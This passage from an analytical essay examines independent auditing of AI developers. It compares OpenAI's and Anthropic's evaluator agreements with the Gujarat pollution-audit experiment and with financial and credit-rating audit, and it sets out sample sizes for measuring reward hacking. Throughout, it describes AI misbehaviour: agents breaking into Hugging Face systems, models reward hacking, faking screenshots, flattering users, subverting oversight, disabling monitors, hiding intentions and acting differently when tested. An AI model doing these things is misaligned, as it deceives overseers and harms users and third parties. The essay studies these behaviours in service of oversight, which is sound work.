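Goodfire, by contrast, will monitor training runs and help debug unwanted behavior. Although it will publish some of what it learns, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its role doesn't include checking what OpenAI tells the public. TheZvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

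OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself writes, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and offers each one different terms. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

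OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that researchers use. TheZvi accepts that the program may well satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI mentioned when it announced the pilots, though the company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

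The program is still a large improvement on what came before. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or roughly 500 person-days. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 person-days. Evaluators get even less time for short tests before a release. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, whereas AEF-1, a standard several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

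Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power. An evaluator that refuses loses its access, while the company can invite another or nobody. The assessors won one useful concession, the right to describe the limits of their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers should therefore at least learn if OpenAI turns down a request for records of reward hacking.

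### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo accepted the unusual condition that it cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumors, and a careful reporter would also want a second source. But at OpenAI the second source may be the company itself or records only it can supply. If Apollo had been there in April 2025 and a member of the Model Behavior team had warned it that HH was sycophantic, the best independent proof might have been in the team's Slack channel. Apollo could not have read that channel, so it would have needed OpenAI to confirm the warning.

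Apollo must also consult OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee it hasn't been approved in advance to interview. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak with more people. That helps if the assessors know whom to ask for, but less if an employee knows about a problem the assessors have never heard of and doesn't want management to learn who raised it. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would have solved this.

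The risk to employees is real. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. According to TheZvi, who takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, the ostensible reason was that they inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three have criticized the new agreements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things and that the company is walking back Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

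OpenAI may have had a legitimate secret to protect, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to say less to an assessor when they are unsure what they may share. Anthropic's approach should cause less uncertainty because it lets staff speak freely outside a few excluded categories.

### Which agreements could reveal reward hacking

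METR's review of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run comes closest. METR will be able to sample the model's attempts at tasks, saved versions of the model from different points in training, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. It could use these to estimate how often the model earned a reward by cheating, whether it cheated more as training went on, and how much of the cheating the monitors missed. Knowing how much they missed would help show whether a falling rate of detected cheating means that the model cheats less or hides it better. Because OpenAI specified its largest run, it also can't simply choose one with little cheating for METR to review.

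But one run is a narrow sample. OpenAI's largest run may not include the small reward signal that taught ChatGPT to mention goblins, or the signal based on users' ratings that helped make it flattering. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behavior, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have tentatively agreed on a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring but are still negotiating its scope.

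Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines this as models undermining their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Subverting oversight only partly overlaps with reward hacking. A model that disables a monitor so that it can cheat does both, but a model that copies the grader's answers may not be subverting oversight. Still, Apollo will have to look at what training rewarded, and it has already worked with OpenAI on models that came to favor their graders over human instructions. It will probably encounter plenty of ordinary cheating, but its reports will include much of it only if Apollo considers it relevant.

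Of the three announcements, only Transluce's names reward hacking as a target. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, so it could notice missing tests. A similar review in early 2025 could have revealed that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The longer assessment planned for 2027 should also cover how test results affect release decisions, which would have been relevant to HH too.

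However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so under these terms the public would not have learned what Transluce found about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives the directors a source of information besides management, but the committee can keep the findings to itself.

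METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than any of these. Its team could check whether a system card fairly describes reward hacking in training, such as the credential guessing that Anthropic accidentally rewarded. This is close to an audit. TheZvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. But METR focuses on severe risks, and it may reasonably decide that its six people should work on other things.

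None of the announced scopes includes engagement metrics or A/B tests. Transluce's interest in manipulation comes closest, and could lead it to examine OpenAI's tests for sycophancy. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, which may keep it from seeing the conversations where flattery would show up. One innocent explanation for the gap is that the companies made their pledges after their agents had broken into other people's systems, a kind of danger METR and Apollo specialize in. But the evaluators are therefore looking mainly for cheating, which business customers have some chance of catching themselves, while nobody outside the companies checks whether a more flattering chatbot also brings people back more often. OpenAI already collects that data, and could give Transluce a selection of it in 2027.

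### Trade secrets and redactions

Before these agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets, according to Reuters. They also worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. That worry is reasonable because METR now works with both companies. An evaluator who has learned how one company makes its training more efficient could reveal something about the method to the other just by asking a well-informed question.

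Some precautions reduce this risk without affecting an evaluator's findings. OpenAI provides Transluce's staff with on-site devices and can screen the staff for conflicts of interest. Its protocols for all assessors include cool-off periods, presumably to stop people from going straight to a competitor. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture, which METR mostly doesn't need to investigate how a model behaves.

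Redaction is a harder problem because the redacted information may itself be the evidence. METR faced this problem in two reports published on November 5, the most substantial results of its access to Anthropic so far. They came from a separate project that began well before the embedded program and allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Over about eleven weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

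In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see roughly how much is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

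Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. This is a better argument than commercial secrecy alone, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the details that would help rivals go faster also give Anthropic an advantage over them.

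METR's other report is closer to an audit. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. With its access to private records, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic let the finding stand, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

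Similar work on reward hacking should usually need fewer redactions. A competitor learns little from knowing that a model cheated in 5% of its training attempts at coding tasks, or that the company's monitor missed half of those cases. It might learn more from the design of the tasks or from the fix. An evaluator could therefore publish how often a model cheated and whether the system card reflected this, while leaving out most of the technical causes. The exception is when the cause is the important finding, for instance if a company knew it was rewarding flattery and carried on.

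In its October post, Anthropic gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material. A company that applied that label broadly could redact the rate of cheating in training. An agreement could prevent this by listing in advance the figures that an evaluator may always publish, just as METR's agreement with Anthropic defines what the company may remove.

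## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and financial audit

A right to publish helps little if the auditor prefers not to use it. An auditor with no product of its own can still depend on the company it examines, as Accenture depends on Anthropic for its fee. The best experimental evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### How plants bought clean reports

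In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Most of these plants hired and paid private audit firms. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their findings to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

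The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and set rules to limit it. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

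### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

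1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

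Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a second reading. The researchers could then compare the emissions auditors reported with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 85% | About 67% |
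| Readings within the limit when the colleges repeated them | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit when repeated | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The dust readings show how auditors under the old system had been inventing data. The auditors put almost three-quarters of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. But 59% of the repeat readings were above the limit, whereas they would have clustered just below it if plants had really been aiming there. Auditors evidently still invented some data under the new system.

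Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at an assigned plant than at a plant that had hired it. The new system therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

One weakness is that about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely not to submit one. When the researchers adjusted for measurable differences between plants that did and didn't submit, the effect on false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

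Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the four researchers' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the estimate for false reports, since it depends partly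 on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Which part of the treatment worked

Every plant in the new system got all four changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditor. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

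The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy only in the second year, when the pollution they reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The timing suggests that the bonuses mattered, but something else could have changed at the start of that year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants soon after the colleges had checked their work at one.

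If the higher fee had worked simply by making audit firms richer, firms working in both systems would have improved at all of their plants, and they did not. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee would have had much effect without the checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of taking measurements.

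Gujarat later adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants still pay for the audits, but they cannot offer more for a more favorable report. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) put random assignment into national audit rules and left the fees to later guidelines.

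J-PAL gives no figures on audit accuracy since Gujarat expanded the system. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects could fade over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### Financial audit after Enron

American companies, like Gujarat's plants under the old system, choose and pay their own auditors. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also selling it consulting services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. But it left companies paying their auditors, and it did not require them to change audit firms regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities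 and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recommended this.

The American system therefore relies on something like Gujarat's repeat checks but does not assign auditors at random. Its central pool pays the people who check the auditors, not the auditors themselves. The SEC (2026) approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the oversight board, most of which comes from a levy on public companies and brokers.

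The board seems to have done some good. After its oversight began, investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results for the six largest firms in the latest inspections, but this is weaker evidence because results can also improve when inspectors demand less.

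An overseer can come under pressure too. The SEC controls the board's budget and cut it by 9.4% for 2026. In January the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who worked at the audit firm EY for forty years before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). His experience is useful, but EY is one of the firms the board inspects. The law also requires the board to keep its investigations confidential until a settlement or final decision. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant says audit firms use this requirement to "slow roll" cases and delay disclosure by years.

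### When paid auditors stay honest

Being paid by a client does not always make an auditor lenient. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied the warnings that auditors must sometimes attach to a company's accounts when it may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings, so if consulting fees bought leniency, auditors who earned more from consulting should have issued fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and either consulting fees or audit fees. They suggest that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain by pleasing a client.

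Evidence from other countries is mixed. Higher fees do not seem to make auditors more lenient with private companies in Norway, but auditors in Australia who earned larger consulting fees issued fewer warnings to struggling clients.

These results are compatible with Gujarat's. DeFond and colleagues compared companies that paid their auditors more with companies that paid less, but all of them had chosen their own auditor, so the comparison can't show how auditors would have behaved if somebody else had chosen and paid them. Financial auditors also face investors who read their reports and may sue over a bad one, whereas the reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that had come to mostly ignore them. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

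### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Agencies used to charge investors for these ratings, but later charged the companies selling the bonds, known as issuers. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974, after its rival Moody's had already done so. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose after the switch until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater, in bonds from which S&P could expect larger fees or that had lower credit quality.

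Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. A company may share more private information with an agency it has hired, and there is evidence that after issuers began paying agencies, those agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. AI companies could make the same argument for choosing evaluators they trust.

By the 2000s, agencies were earning fees for rating securities built from large pools of loans, many of which later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency's ratings of these securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. This suggests that some people at the agency could see the problem but were not setting the initial ratings. Moody's employees later testified that, after going public,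 the company had encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share.

Going back to investor payment would not remove bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes research in which ratings shifted with the paying investor's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An AI auditor funded by a developer's rivals, or by donors worried about AI, might have reason to make its findings sound alarming.

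### Why paying for catches can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a game-theory model of AI auditing to argue that paying auditors for each violation they find can leave no good auditors in the market, even though it gives them a reason to look hard.

In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The government wants good auditing but can't tell directly which auditors are good. The model is most interesting when companies behave safely under a good auditor and cut corners under a poor one, who never catches them.

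Suppose good auditing costs 1 unit more than poor auditing, and the government offers 1.2 units for each company audited.

| Payment rule | Good auditor's profit, when companies behave safely | Poor auditor's profit, when companies cut corners | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 | Poor auditing |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | Poor auditing |
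| Fee, withdrawn if the auditor misses unsafe behavior | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 | Good auditing |

A good auditor paid by bounty deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it finds no violations and cannot recover its costs. Auditors stop investing, companies notice, and the unsafe behavior returns. A larger bounty doesn't help, because nobody collects it while companies are behaving safely. Bova recommends "Vigilant Incentives", the last rule in the table, which pays auditors for deterring violations as well as for finding them. In Bova's simulations, paying even a fifth of the money as bounties undid the benefit.

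Bova adds that bounties tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, and that reputation can have the same effect if auditors win business mainly by finding violations. An AI evaluator known for dramatic discoveries may face this temptation even if it takes no fee.

Vigilant Incentives work only if the government can discover what an auditor missed. In the table, a poor auditor always loses its fee. If the government discovered only half of the misses, a poor auditor would keep 0.6 units on average, three times a good auditor's profit. The fee would then have to be more than 2 units to make good auditing worthwhile. Gujarat addressed this problem with repeat measurements. Its accuracy bonus was closer to Vigilant Incentives than to a bounty, because auditors earned it for matching the repeat readings, whether or not the plant was over the limit.

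The argument against bounties applies more to how companies report reward hacking than to reward hacking itself. Unlike Bova's companies, which can simply choose to be safe, developers cannot choose to have a model that never cheats. AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it checked, so an auditor paid for each kind of cheating it found would be unlikely to run out of work. But companies can choose whether to describe the cheating accurately. If an auditor earned money only by catching misleading system cards, it would lose its income once companies became honest, and they might then have less reason to stay honest.

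### How far this applies to AI

Gujarat's results are a good reason to stop AI companies from choosing their auditor and setting its fee, as long as someone also checks the auditor's work. But AI lacks several of the conditions that helped the experiment succeed.

There are far fewer AI companies to audit than plants in Gujarat. If an auditor fakes its reports on ten plants, and each report has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one is checked is 89%. For an auditor with two AI companies as clients, it is 36%. Somebody would therefore need to check nearly every AI audit, which is affordable when there are only a few. Each client would also provide a larger share of an auditor's income. In Bova's simulations, Vigilant Incentives reduced unsafe behavior less with about 10 AI companies than with 50.

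There are already a few dozen AI evaluation organizations, and Gujarat's experiment involved only 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, so the number of auditors is a smaller problem than it may seem. But Gujarat's auditors all did the same standardized job, while an evaluator that specializes in biological weapons can't easily replace one that studies cheating in training. A new auditor also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this is a problem, as in financial audit, but an auditor may grow closer to its client over several years.

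There is also no agreed standard for measuring reward hacking. Gujarat's dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. Without a similar standard for AI, two honest auditors could easily report different rates of reward hacking for the same model, which would make it hard to penalize either for inaccuracy. Checking an AI audit should be easier in one respect, because a saved record of a model's work stays the same, while a plant's emissions can change between visits. A second auditor can therefore apply the same definition to the same evidence.

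More accurate audits may also change companies' behavior less than they did in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants risked losing their electricity. No regulator has set a limit on how often a model may cheat, so an AI company would have to fear something else, such as a lawsuit or losing customers.

The biggest difference is who controls the evidence. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when an auditor was coming and could clean up temporarily, but the auditor could still take a sample from the chimney. India's 2025 rules give auditors on government assignments the right to enter a site and collect samples. An AI auditor can test a released model but depends on the company for internal records. If the company leaves some out, an honest auditor may reach the wrong conclusion, and a second auditor who receives the same files will probably repeat the mistake.

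## What an auditor of reward hacking would need

An auditor's access to evidence matters as much as who pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues have made the fullest proposal for what an AI auditor should see. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checks on developers' safety and security claims and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Some of the 48 authors work for organizations that could do this auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the demand for it.

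The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harmful social effects such as addiction to AI. Cheating and sycophancy both count as unintended behavior, and sycophancy could also count as a social effect when it makes people dependent on a chatbot. This scope is broader than that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements, which leave out engagement.

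Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding that is right about one model can be misleading about the rest. An auditor who had checked only ChatGPT in July 2026 would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Findings can also go out of date. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to restrain HH, it changed the product without changing the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the conditions behind them change.

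### The four Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims.

**AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, switch off its safety filters, and see a small amount of non-public information. This is enough to run private tests for cheating or flattery. It would probably have been enough to catch HH's flattery before launch, but not to learn that HH raised daily returns or that OpenAI's own staff had doubts about it.

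**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months. The auditor also receives samples of training and testing logs, some training data, and records of past incidents and release decisions, and interviews staff in several departments, including product. The auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at this level to reveal sloppiness, gaps between policy and practice, and cherry-picked test results. Such an audit could have revealed that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, as well as the Model Behavior team's warning. It could still miss anything outside the sampled records, or a long effort to hide something.

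An audit at **AAL-3, high assurance,** lasts for years. The auditor can inspect the inner workings of every model, read internal messages about safety, follow launch decisions as staff make them, and examine any other system or process it chooses. Such an auditor could have read the Slack channel about HH and asked why OpenAI kept GG. It should catch most concealment, but not skillful tampering with the monitoring.

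**AAL-4, very high assurance,** is for a company that may be trying to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams would use tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Nothing in the known cases of reward hacking suggests that a company falsified its logs, so AAL-4 would probably be excessive for this problem alone.

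The next table applies the levels to the records that matter most for reward hacking. The costs are very rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who also predicted, in January 2026, when each level would be feasible.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models and weights | Company's statements about training | Not listed by name | Yes | Yes, with checks for hidden training |
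| Training transcripts | No | Samples | Yes | Yes, from tamper-evident logs |
| A/B test results | No | Not listed; product staff could describe them | If the auditor asks | If the auditor asks |
| Unpublished evaluations | No | Samples of testing logs | Yes, barring skilled concealment | Yes, with checks for selective disclosure |
| Launch decisions | Limited information on the audited system | Records and interviews | As they happen | As they happen |
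| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Early 2027 at best | Late 2027 at best |

METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2 so far. The largest developers should be able to afford an AAL-2 audit, since OpenAI takes in about $1 million every ten minutes. But such an audit could still omit reward signals and A/B tests, the two records most useful for explaining sycophancy. The audit agreement should therefore list both, rather than leaving them for AAL-3.

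### Tracing a hack to its cause

An auditor might confirm that a company's published rate of cheating is accurate and still not know why the model cheats. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a way to find out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing each investigation.

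The investigators would begin with much the same questions that outside researchers later asked about the Hugging Face attack, such as how the models reasoned and whether they colluded. They would then look for the cause in training, checking whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behavior and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause.

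If an agent faked a screenshot to show that its work was finished, investigators could run the same model on similar tasks, some of them impossible, to see when it fakes evidence. They could also run an automatic classifier over the training data to count how often faked evidence had earned a reward. The developer could then retrain the model without those examples, which researchers call an ablation test. If the faking largely disappeared, the examples probably caused it.

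METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry. Retraining a large model is expensive, though a smaller model may be enough to test some explanations. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face inquiry ruled out all of these experiments.

It would be better to start auditing before a disaster happens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analyzing a developer's internal incidents and checking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behavior. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) goes further, proposing that outsiders examine the training run itself. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, but records from the training run would also help auditors investigate reward hacking.

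Apollo describes three kinds of assessment. Evaluators could test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They could inspect the training data, the reward models and the model's attempts at tasks. They could also review the developer's record of what its staff noticed during training and how they responded.

An auditor would need access to training checkpoints, which can reveal trends that the released model would not. For example, MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a version of o3 without safety training sided with its grader 40% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 87% at a late one.

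The record of how staff responded to cheating may matter more for underreporting. When they notice cheating during training, they can repair the faulty grader, or they can leave it and add examples of good behavior. If they repeatedly train on better-looking reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Apollo points out that each response can be reasonable while the sequence has much the same effect as training the model to look good. An auditor with only the final model and its low cheating rate could not tell how staff had responded.

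### How many sessions an auditor needs

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its coding sessions contain a hack. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no hacks in n randomly chosen sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough sessions that it would find none at most 5% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

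So the auditor needs about 3,000 sessions with no hacks. If the detector misses some hacks, the auditor needs more sessions. For a detector that catches a share s of hacks and raises no false alarms, the number is roughly 3,000/s.

| What the auditor has | Sessions needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| A perfect detector that finds no hacks | About 3,000 |
| A perfect detector that finds one hack | About 4,700 |
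| A detector that misses half of all hacks and finds none | About 6,000 |
| A detector that caught four of five known hacks and now finds none | Up to about 8,700 |

An auditor who used the detector that misses half of all hacks but stopped at 3,000 sessions could claim only that fewer than 1 in 500 sessions contain a hack. The last row is based on METR's monitor for an older Claude model, which caught four of five known cases. With so few cases, the monitor's true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 34%. Testing the detector on more known hacks would take less work than reading thousands of extra sessions.

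A larger sample does not help if the company chooses easy sessions. Suppose one session in ten involves long, difficult work, and 2% of those contain a hack, compared with 0.01% of the easy ones. The overall rate is then about 1 in 480, more than twice what the company claims. An auditor who drew 3,000 sessions at random would have only a 0.2% chance of finding no hacks. If the company supplied 3,000 easy sessions instead, the chance would be 74%. The company could skew the sample this way without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by leaving out long projects because they contain customers' confidential code.

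The auditor needs a list of all the sessions and must itself choose which ones to examine. The company could first commit to a numbered list, and the auditor could then pick numbers at random. Comparing the list with billing records or computing use would help show whether any sessions were missing.

The sample should also include many users, since a single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion that Transluce found. If the auditor takes 30 sessions from each of 100 users, and sessions from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, those 3,000 sessions provide about as much information as 770 independent ones and would support a claim of only about 1 in 260.

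An auditor needs far fewer sessions to show that a problem exists than to measure how often it occurs. At the 2% rate of severe misrepresentation that Transluce found, 150 random sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. To estimate OpenAI's rate of about one serious overreach in 400 tasks to within a fifth, an auditor would need roughly 100 cases, which means examining about 40,000 tasks.

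The auditor could write a classifier for the company to run on the chosen sessions, then read only those it flags and a random sample of the rest. OpenAI and METR did something similar with o3, on METR's own queries. With customers' sessions, this would expose less private data than reading them all, but the auditor would still need proof that the company had run the classifier on every chosen session.

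### Whether a model recognizes the audit

Auditors also need their own tests, because ordinary sessions may not include rare or dangerous situations. But a model that recognizes a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied this problem with Petri, an automated tool that uses one AI model to create a scenario and test another.

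The team ran 50 audits for reward hacking, ten in each of five scenarios. In each audit, the model had to fix a bug and was told not to change the tests, but at least one test was impossible to pass. A language model judge then compared each audit with real coding sessions, one at a time, and tried to pick out the audit. It was wrong in only 4.6% of comparisons, whereas it would have been wrong about half the time if it could not tell them apart.

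When the team then let Petri use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the judge was wrong 32.8% of the time. An auditor can therefore learn more with a company's real materials than from its model alone. The figure is not a general measure of realism, though, because the real sessions were 25 transcripts of the first author's use of Claude Code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reward hack significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. The crude audits may have measured its behavior well enough. But the judge could still identify most of the realistic audits, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that models may change their behavior only when they are almost certain whether they are in a test. Results could also differ for other models.

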